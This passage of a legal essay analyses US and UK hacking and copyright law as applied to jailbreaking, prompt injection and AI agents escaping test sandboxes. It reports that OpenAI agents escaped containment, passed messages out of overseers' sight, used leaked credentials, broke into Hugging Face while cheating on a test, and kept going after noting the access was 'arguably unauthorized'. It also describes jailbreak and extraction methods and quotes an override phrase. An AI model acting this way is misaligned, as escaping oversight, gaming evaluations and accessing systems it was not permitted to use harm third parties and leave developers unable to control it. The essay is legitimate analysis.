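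The narrow view seems more convincing for an ordinary jailbreak. When a chatbot writes a racist joke, the joke doesn't exist until the chatbot composes it, so it is odd to say that the student obtained information "located in" an area she couldn't enter. The broad view also covers far too many people. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a question about the safe dose of a medicine, a user might rephrase it and get an answer. If every filter counted as a gate, that user would have committed the same offence as the student, and companies could create federal crimes by adjusting their filters. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading partly because it would have made so many ordinary computer users criminals.

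Extracting secrets that already exist, such as a system prompt or training data, is riskier. In a well-known 2023 attack, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever. A company could describe this as taking information from a database without permission.

Albert and colleagues also point out that commentators often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2016) regards SQL injection as unauthorized access. The comparison is only partly apt, because a chatbot's text box is meant to take commands, unlike a web form that asks for a surname.

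Albert and colleagues suggest that courts might come to see a language model as just a powerful database with no separate areas inside it, and that this would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow liability, because someone allowed to use the model would have no forbidden area to reach.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a copyright infringement suit by the *New York Times*. It told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms. A student who tests a model might reasonably worry about receiving a letter that makes the same accusation.

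### Prompts that cause damage

The damage provisions add little risk for a student who only gets text out of a model. They define damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts generally don't count the disclosure of a secret as damage, because the owner can still use the information, as a company can still use a system prompt that has leaked.

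Albert and colleagues think a company might still use (a)(5)(C) to recover what it spent responding to a leak, because they describe the provision as covering damage *or* loss. The statute requires damage *and* loss, so the cost of a response alone should not be enough. The provision also applies only to people with no authorization at all, which excludes most account holders.

Interfering with the service, however, can count as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union organised so many calls and emails to a housebuilder that the company had trouble using its systems. A federal appeals court accepted this as damage, even though nobody had broken into anything. By the same logic, a prompt that makes a chatbot unavailable to other customers, or corrupts the answers they receive, could be damage too. Whoever brought the case under (a)(5)(A) would have to show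 that the student intended this result and that her prompt caused it. Causation could be difficult to prove because models sometimes behave strangely without being tampered with.

The student might also put an instruction in a document and wait for a model to read it. If she uploads the document to her own account, her legal position is much the same as if she had typed the instruction herself. The case is different if she posts it on a public website, where a stranger's AI assistant reads it and sends her the stranger's emails. She never logged in to the stranger's account. Albert and colleagues observe that the stranger, who has permission to use the assistant, is arguably the one who accessed the system, and did so without knowing about the instruction. A prosecutor could reply that the stranger was the student's tool, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory and doubt that a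 court would necessarily accept it.

They may be too optimistic. A criminal who emails a virus can't expect to escape liability just because the victim opened the attachment, and a court could easily treat a hidden instruction the same way. The stranger's emails are also the kind of private information that hacking laws exist to protect. A tester studying these attacks can avoid the problem by creating both accounts herself and filling the inbox with invented messages.

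The First Amendment might give her another defence, since she is writing in English. Courts protect source code as speech but give the government more freedom to regulate what code does. In a 2008 case, *MBTA v. Anderson*, Boston's transit authority used (a)(5)(A) to try to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. At a hearing, the judge doubted that a talk to an audience was a "transmission" under the provision, but the parties settled before he wrote an opinion. Albert and colleagues think a claim based on a sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would probably fail under the First Amendment, though they acknowledge the counterargument that a sentence typed to make a machine do something works much like code.

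### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

None of these arguments would help a tester who uses stolen credentials, because she has bypassed an access restriction without authorization. Microsoft sued over such conduct in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The suit also concerns bypassed safeguards, so it may look like a precedent against jailbreaking.

According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants stole paying customers' API keys, the strings of characters that identify a customer's software to a service. They used the keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and sold this access to others. Their software tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts and showed users when a prompt had set off the content filter. Microsoft alleged that this helped them learn how to get around the filter, and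 that they generated thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

Microsoft's CFAA claim relies on the stolen keys. Microsoft alleges that the computers are not open to the general public and that the defendants entered them without authorization. It also accuses three users who, it says, do not appear to have made any forbidden content. Microsoft would have had no reason to include them if it thought bypassing the filter was the CFAA offence. To meet the $5,000 threshold, Microsoft cited months of work by its staff and outside lawyers and the value of the services taken.

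Microsoft's copyright claim, under section 1201, covered both the stolen keys and, separately, the use of "technical means to circumvent the normal operation" of its content filters. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. If a court accepted the argument about filters, companies could use it to sue people who jailbreak models from their own accounts.

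There is no sign that the court in Microsoft's suit over an Azure abuse network decided whether jailbreaking is lawful. Microsoft filed the suit under seal, and the judge authorized it to seize a website used in the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois, without giving up the right to sue again, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, presents the seizure as the result and mentions no final judgment. An order made at the start of a case, before the defendants have argued their side, would be weak authority on the lawfulness of jailbreaking anyway.

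### The Justice Department's promise

The student has less to fear from federal prosecutors than the text of the CFAA suggests. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve security or safety, either for that type of device or online service or for its users. The policy does not protect someone who commits extortion and calls it research.

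The definition fits some AI testing well. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak emails is clearly a security flaw. The case of a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb is less clear, since nobody's computer or data is at risk. A chatbot that gives women's job applications lower scores probably falls outside the policy. The definition mentions "safety" only in the part about how the researcher uses the results, so the flaw she is looking for still has to be a security flaw.

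The department has known about this gap for some time. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported, in its account of a 2024 copyright rulemaking, that the department was exploring how to protect people who disclose AI flaws. In early 2026 CyberScoop reported that HackerOne had pressed for guidance on AI and that the department had not yet provided any.

Even a better policy would leave the student at some legal risk. The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, so courts don't have to follow it and the Justice Department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also doesn't prevent companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges under state law. Kerr notes that all fifty states have their own laws against unauthorized access.

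California's CDAFA differs from the CFAA in ways that could matter for someone with a valid account, although Albert and colleagues describe the two laws as very similar. CDAFA makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer system and then, without permission, take, copy or use data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that this offence does not require unauthorized access. A company suing under CDAFA also doesn't need to show $5,000 of loss. A California developer might therefore have a stronger claim under state law than under federal law against a student who extracts its system prompt.

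British law is also broad. Even if she obtains nothing, a tester commits the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if she makes a computer perform a function, intends to get access to a program or data, and knows that this access is unauthorized.

### Digital locks under section 1201

Unlike the CFAA, section 1201 can apply to someone who never enters anyone else's computer, as long as the lock she bypasses controls access to a copyrighted work. Park and Albert call it one of the biggest legal barriers to security research. Most courts don't accept fair use as a defence, so a researcher can be liable for bypassing a lock even if copyright law would have let her use the work behind it.

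Courts have applied section 1201 to copy protection on DVDs and games, to the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and to software that blocks cheating players. A chatbot's safeguards have a different purpose, which is to control what the model produces. Someone who gets a forbidden answer has not gained access to the company's source code, and the answer is usually not a copyrighted work that the company had locked away. Microsoft tried to get around this difficulty by arguing that its filters are themselves creative works, based on "a multitude of nuanced artistic and safety considerations".

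A ruling in OpenAI's favour also helps people who jailbreak its models. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed under section 1201 that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files, which ask automated programs not to copy certain pages of a website. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that such a file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who writes about technology, describes the ruling as the first on this point in AI copyright litigation.

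A system prompt instruction that tells a model not to discuss explosives is also a written request, which the model may or may not follow. A separate program that blocks the model's answer is more like a fence, so the comparison doesn't settle every case.

Using stolen credentials is the clearest violation of the CFAA, but it is uncertain whether it also violates section 1201. Several courts have held that entering a valid username and password is not circumvention, even when the person has no right to use them, because the access control is working as its owner intended. At least one California court has disagreed. The same dispute would affect Microsoft's claim about API keys.

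Researchers who do bypass a real lock can rely on some exemptions. Congress wrote two permanent ones into the statute, one for security testing with the permission of the computer's owner or operator and one for encryption research. According to Park and Albert, nobody had successfully used either as a defence in court by 2024.

The Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The one for good-faith security research is broader and does not always require permission. It covers work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's computer if the owner or operator agrees. A student can meet this condition by downloading a model and running it on her own laptop, but she can't meet it when testing ChatGPT unless OpenAI agrees, because that model runs on computers OpenAI controls.

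Section 1201 also bans distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, and the temporary exemptions don't apply to this ban. If jailbreaking isn't circumvention, a program that automates jailbreaks should not be a circumvention tool either. The risk is greater for software that breaks encryption. Apple brought a claim under this ban against Corellium, which sells software that imitates an iPhone and is useful to security researchers. The companies settled before a court decided the claim.

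### The request for an AI exemption

In the Copyright Office rulemaking that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for a new exemption that would let them bypass technical measures on generative AI systems to study problems such as bias, which the existing security exemption may not cover. A group of academics supported the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that proposed its own wording. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the office in favour of specific legal protection for AI research. Prosecutors rarely support limits on an anti-hacking law, and the department's letter suggested that it did not think the existing exemption clearly covered this work.

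The Librarian accepted that the research was valuable but refused the exemption. Part of the reason was that the Copyright Office did not think section 1201 prohibited the methods that researchers were mainly worried about. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three that the Office placed outside the ban:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
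- getting around rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can make in a given time.

The Center presents this as good news, and for most independent researchers it probably is. A student threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak can now cite the Copyright Office's view. The Center's account does come from the winning side, though, because the Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office for this clarification.

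The Copyright Office's reading protects a researcher less than an exemption would have, because an exemption would bind the courts, but they can reject the Office's reading. Two months after the rulemaking ended, Microsoft filed a suit in which it later argued that bypassing content filters did violate section 1201. The Office's clarification also covers these methods only when a researcher uses no others. If she has to break encryption to study whether a system discriminates, she may still be liable, because her purpose is not security.

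The Office's view also does not affect contracts or other laws, so a company could still cite a second account in a CFAA claim.

The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027. The Copyright Office takes comments roughly a year before each decision, so the next chance to request an AI exemption is around the end of 2026. Petitioners will have to show that section 1201 is preventing useful research, which will be hard because the Office has already decided that the section doesn't prohibit the most common methods. A narrower request might do better, for example one limited to researchers who need to get past encryption to test for bias. But it would help far fewer people and do nothing for a student with a chat account, whose remaining risks come from her contract and from anti-hacking law.

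## When an agent under test breaks into outside systems

Hacking laws pose little legal risk to a developer until its model reaches someone else's computers. Several such containment failures became public in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best documented because OpenAI published a long technical report on it and let outside researchers investigate.

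### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open because it had no internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. Within days, agents were using that service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the notes and some of the forbidden internet use.

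Agents had also begun using strangers' Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May an agent with permission to use the internet searched the platform for a file containing a login token that somebody had left exposed. On 26 May other agents used more of these tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July break-in.

The next warnings came from ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. On 26 June, agents in this test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call let the run continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The response leaders did not realise that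 the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The next day, the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

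The agents broke in to look for answers to the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating, and the break-in did not improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the string.

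Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network started another investigation. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and the two companies compared their evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

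For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions on its own systems over two and a half days. The figures are compatible because METR counted agents rather than actions, and over a longer period.

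### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own hacking tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. A configuration mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection. Two of the three had not noticed anything, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

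On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on an incident in one of its own evaluations. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, warns against treating these three events as one problem, because different control failures seem to have caused them. The difference matters legally. OpenAI's agents defeated its controls after a series of warnings, whereas Anthropic describes a connection that should not have existed, which sounds more like ordinary carelessness than conscious risk-taking.

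OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed other targets, including government websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In June, one agent had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia learned of it from an email. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

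### Whether the developer accessed the computer

The CFAA punishes people and companies, not software, so a claimant has to show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. On that view, OpenAI accessed the servers through its software, much as a person accesses a website through a browser.

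The main litigation over AI agents' access to outside systems concerns shopping. In March 2026, a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from deploying its browser agent to help Amazon customers make purchases, according to Zefang Wu's commentary in a Harvard law journal. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray analysed a decision in the dispute that August. According to the firm's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the outside server. Under this interpretation, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives businesses limited protection against unwanted agents.

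That reasoning does little to help OpenAI. Perplexity could point to a customer who had an Amazon account and had asked for the shopping to be done. OpenAI ran its agents on computers it controlled, in a test it had set, with no customer involved.

A contracted evaluator might face more legal risk. Evaluators often run the sandbox on their own machines while the model runs on the developer's. If an agent escapes, the evaluator's machine contacts the outside server, even though the developer's model wrote the commands. A court that focused on system architecture could decide that the evaluator accessed the server. The contract between the evaluator and the developer might settle which of them pays, but it would not bind the victim.

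### Whether anyone intended the break-in

Intent is a much bigger obstacle to liability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer could still be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. OpenAI had assigned a highly capable model to exploit software, switched off safeguards and left a restricted path towards the internet. A prosecutor or claimant could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

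The provision is difficult to apply to a developer that carelessly lets an agent out. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, and this developer was only reckless about the access.

Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), probably the closest precedent. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show how weak computer security was. He meant it to spread quietly and tried to limit the copying, but misjudged how fast it would spread, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and research centres around the country. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The federal appeals court for New York upheld his conviction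 because the law at the time required intent only for the unauthorized access.

The case shows that a person can commit the offence through a program that runs without further direction, even if he doesn't choose each target. But Morris wrote his program to get into computers where he had no account, so he clearly intended unauthorized access. OpenAI meant its agents to attack test software in a sandbox. The case would be a much better precedent if OpenAI had released its agents onto the internet to see what they could break into.

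The *Morris* court also quoted a Senate committee report from 1986, when Congress raised the mental state required for unlawful access from knowledge to intent. The committee wanted to punish deliberate unauthorized access, but not access that was mistaken, inadvertent or careless. OpenAI's lawyers would surely quote the same passage.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car's system. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Like Morris, though, Porsche meant to reach the computers, and only the damage was accidental.

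A claimant could instead argue that the agents themselves had the intent. One OpenAI agent wrote during the attack that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and that this was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an email, it would be very damaging evidence against the company, because American companies are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. But a court that treats an agent as a tool can't easily treat the agent's reasoning as the company's state of mind. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

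Another approach would be to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. One OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and other staff knew in early July that agents had taken over the package service. Together, these facts might prove that the company knew its agents were escaping. But other courts have been reluctant to combine scattered pieces of knowledge into an intention, and it is hard to see how several people who did not want a break-in could jointly have intended one.

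The CFAA also favors developers by barring private lawsuits under it for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Hugging Face could respond that its claim was about a break-in rather than a defective product. But the claim would look more like the kind Congress excluded the more it depended on the sandbox being badly built. An ordinary negligence claim doesn't face this restriction or require proof of intent.

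On the most convincing reading, an accidental escape does not violate the CFAA, however careless the developer was. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the general point that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, says some legal experts thought criminal investigations would face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that the companies had designed their models to hack into other networks.

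This conclusion does not protect an employee who sees an agent attacking a stranger's server and deliberately lets it continue. Someone at the company then knows about the access and has chosen not to end it. It is debatable whether failing to stop an intrusion counts as intentional access, but a jury might not be persuaded by a distinction between the two.

### When a known risk becomes something worse

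A second escape is harder to excuse than the first. In Tucker's report, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. This is a good description of recklessness or negligence but not of intent, and repeated escapes alone would not make the developer's conduct intentional.

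This probably has a limit. Criminal law often treats a result as intended if the defendant was practically certain it would happen. A developer that reran the same test after ten escapes, without fixing the sandbox, could hardly call the eleventh an accident. One earlier escape, followed by a serious attempt at repair, would leave the developer far from practically certain of another.

Past incidents matter more in claims that require only foreseeable harm. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports legal experts' view that civil suits would most likely depend on negligence, and that more frequent incidents could make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. The strength of that argument would depend on what the developer knew at the time and how closely the earlier incident resembled the later one.

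By 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests, its staff knew that agents could take over an internal service, and at least one team had seen them reach the internet. A claimant would say that an attack on outsiders was the obvious next step. OpenAI could reply that responders had removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths they knew about, and that the agents got out through a previously undiscovered flaw. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had worked out how the agents were communicating before it restarted the tests. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

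Anthropic's position is different because its incidents had already happened when it began the review that uncovered them, so OpenAI's announcement came too late to warn it. Every developer that ran a similar test after the announcement had been warned. The dates of OpenAI's 80 or more alleged losses of control therefore matter, because an escape in September would damage its case much more than one in April.

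### The suit over California's hacking law

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST is relying on California law to try to avoid the difficulties of federal law.

LASST alleges that OpenAI violated CDAFA, the state's hacking law, in three ways: by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing someone else to do so, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term for harmful code. The access element is easy to meet because CDAFA expressly applies to anyone who "causes to be accessed" a computer, so it matters little whether OpenAI or its agents entered the servers if OpenAI caused the entry.

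CDAFA also has a lower mental-state requirement than the CFAA. It requires knowledge, which California's Penal Code defines as knowledge of the relevant facts, so the defendant need not know that the conduct is illegal. LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the break-in, but it must still show that somebody at OpenAI knew the agents were getting into outside computers without permission.

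LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under the usual federal test, someone is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. LASST can point to the decision to let the test continue on 27 June and the quick restart on 7 July. But OpenAI says its staff investigated the alerts, shut down the compromised service and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. That looks more like an inadequate investigation than a deliberate refusal to investigate. Internal messages could strengthen LASST's case, particularly if they show that the team that saw forbidden internet access in May told its managers, who ignored the warning.

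#### A law against blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused to them by an AI system, the section bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

LASST treats this as an answer to the claim that the agents, rather than OpenAI, did the hacking. It is a good answer to the simplest version of that claim, since OpenAI can't avoid responsibility just by telling the court that its agents acted on their own.

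Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST must still prove its own case. If OpenAI tells the court that no employee knew the agents had reached Hugging Face, it is arguing that LASST has failed to prove knowledge, which CDAFA requires. OpenAI could make the same argument if the escaped program had been a simple script with no AI in it. The section also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Reading the section as removing the need to prove knowledge would turn a hacking offence into something close to strict liability, and the legislature would probably have made such a large change more explicitly.

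The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, so OpenAI may argue that the section doesn't help LASST.

#### An uninvolved plaintiff

CDAFA lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue if a violation causes damage or loss. LASST is neither, so it brought its claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a claimant use a violation of another law as the unlawful practice.

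To sue under this law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff put other projects aside and spent dozens of hours explaining the break-in to regulators, campaign groups and the public. LASST has given three briefings on the break-in.

LASST's argument for standing has some support in California case law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The court required that an organisation spend the resources on a mission it already had, and not merely on preparing for the lawsuit. The doctors' association had spent roughly 200 to 250 hours, and the policy directly affected its members. LASST has spent less time, and the incident did not involve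 its members or its computers. If LASST is found to lack standing, the case could end before a court says anything about AI agents.

Hugging Face would not have this problem, but it has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this. Whatever he meant, OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, and companies often prefer to settle such matters quietly. A victim that does business with the developer may be the least likely to bring a test case.

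#### What an injunction would change

LASST wants court orders and its lawyers' fees. It does not ask for damages, which private claimants can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing outside computers without authorization, or causing such access, directly or through AI agents. Whitmer hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

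An order in those words might change less than he hopes, because OpenAI would not have broken it in July if it did not know about the access then. LASST also asks the court to stop OpenAI from knowingly using unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm. That request could do more, because OpenAI knows which safeguards it has switched off and whether anyone is watching the test, even if it does not know that a particular agent is breaking into a particular company.

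The claim of unfairness could also survive without a CDAFA violation. According to Lotz, LASST argues that OpenAI makes others bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. That argument fits the facts more easily than an allegation that OpenAI knowingly hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI calls the break-in a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

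### The states' cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is in a stronger position than LASST because he can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he lost anything. His office began investigating after the break-in and sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

The state seeks civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (removal of the source of a public danger). It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring.

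California courts have allowed large public nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, after finding that they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. A claim about software tests would be new, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company isn't a nuisance to the public. The state answers that the problem goes far beyond Hugging Face, so its case relies heavily on the figure of 80 incidents.

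California also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas in the investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of every incident it knew about.

One of the state's allegations differs from OpenAI's published account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, but even in OpenAI's version, 12 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the discovery of what they had done there.

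OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He complained that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The complaint is reasonable on grounds of fairness but weak as a legal defence, because it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable if every lab knew about the problem.

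A group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve all materials about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes destroying records much riskier, though it is not an accusation. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in. On 28 September, it asked a court to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

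### Federal enforcement and Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The section specifically mentions people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully and then use that data for a crime.

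A president can tell prosecutors which cases to put first, but only Congress can change what they must prove. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect on the law when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's wording also seems to describe criminals who use AI as a tool more than developers whose tests go wrong. The order may still make investigations more likely, and these are expensive and unpleasant even when they end without charges.

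The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research does not fit a developer in this position well, because OpenAI was testing its own models and nobody was trying to improve Hugging Face's security. A developer's better argument is that it never intended the access.

Senators took up the issue on 30 September at a hearing on "rogue" AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, as proposing the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws may provide some avenues. His view is compatible with doubts about the CFAA, because existing laws also include negligence and consumer protection law. Hawley's rule would go further and make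 a developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Such an inquiry would not have to establish that anyone committed a hacking offence. In the CyberScoop article *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the CFAA, the commission's rules or new federal laws, and that existing laws give no clear-cut answer.

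On 2 December, CyberScoop reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and wanted new rules, while Republicans complained that federal authorities had not enforced existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). But if the CFAA requires someone to have intended the access, stricter enforcement would not solve the problem.

### The same facts under British law

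Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would produce a similar result. The offence in section 1 requires intent to get access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized, but the intent need not relate to any particular computer. A tester who sent an agent onto the internet to break into whatever it could find therefore could not use the fact that the agent chose the target as a defence.

A developer that believed its agents were confined to a sandbox would have a defence, because it did not know they were entering anyone else's computer. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by a person who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it. A person can commit this offence by causing an act as well as by doing it, but must know that the act is unauthorized. As under the CFAA, recklessness about authorization is not enough. Section 3ZA, which covers unauthorized acts that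 cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, also requires this knowledge.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Mental element for the entry or act | Further harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2)(C) | Access a computer without authorization | Intent | Obtains information |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorization | Intent | Damage, caused recklessly |
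| CDAFA, the access offence | Access a computer without permission, or cause such access | Knowledge | None for the offence; damage or loss for a civil suit |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Make a computer perform a function | Intent to get access, and knowledge that it is unauthorized | None |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Do or cause an unauthorized act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized | Intent to impair a computer, or recklessness about it |

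In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in the legislation, because the Act is harder to apply if the real fault is negligence or recklessness in designing, containing or deploying a system. Parliament could create an offence of recklessly releasing a system capable of serious cyber harm. It would then have to decide whether a test inside a sandbox counts as a release, and how much a developer must know about the sandbox's weaknesses before running the test becomes a crime.

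## Negligence and strict liability for harm done by a test

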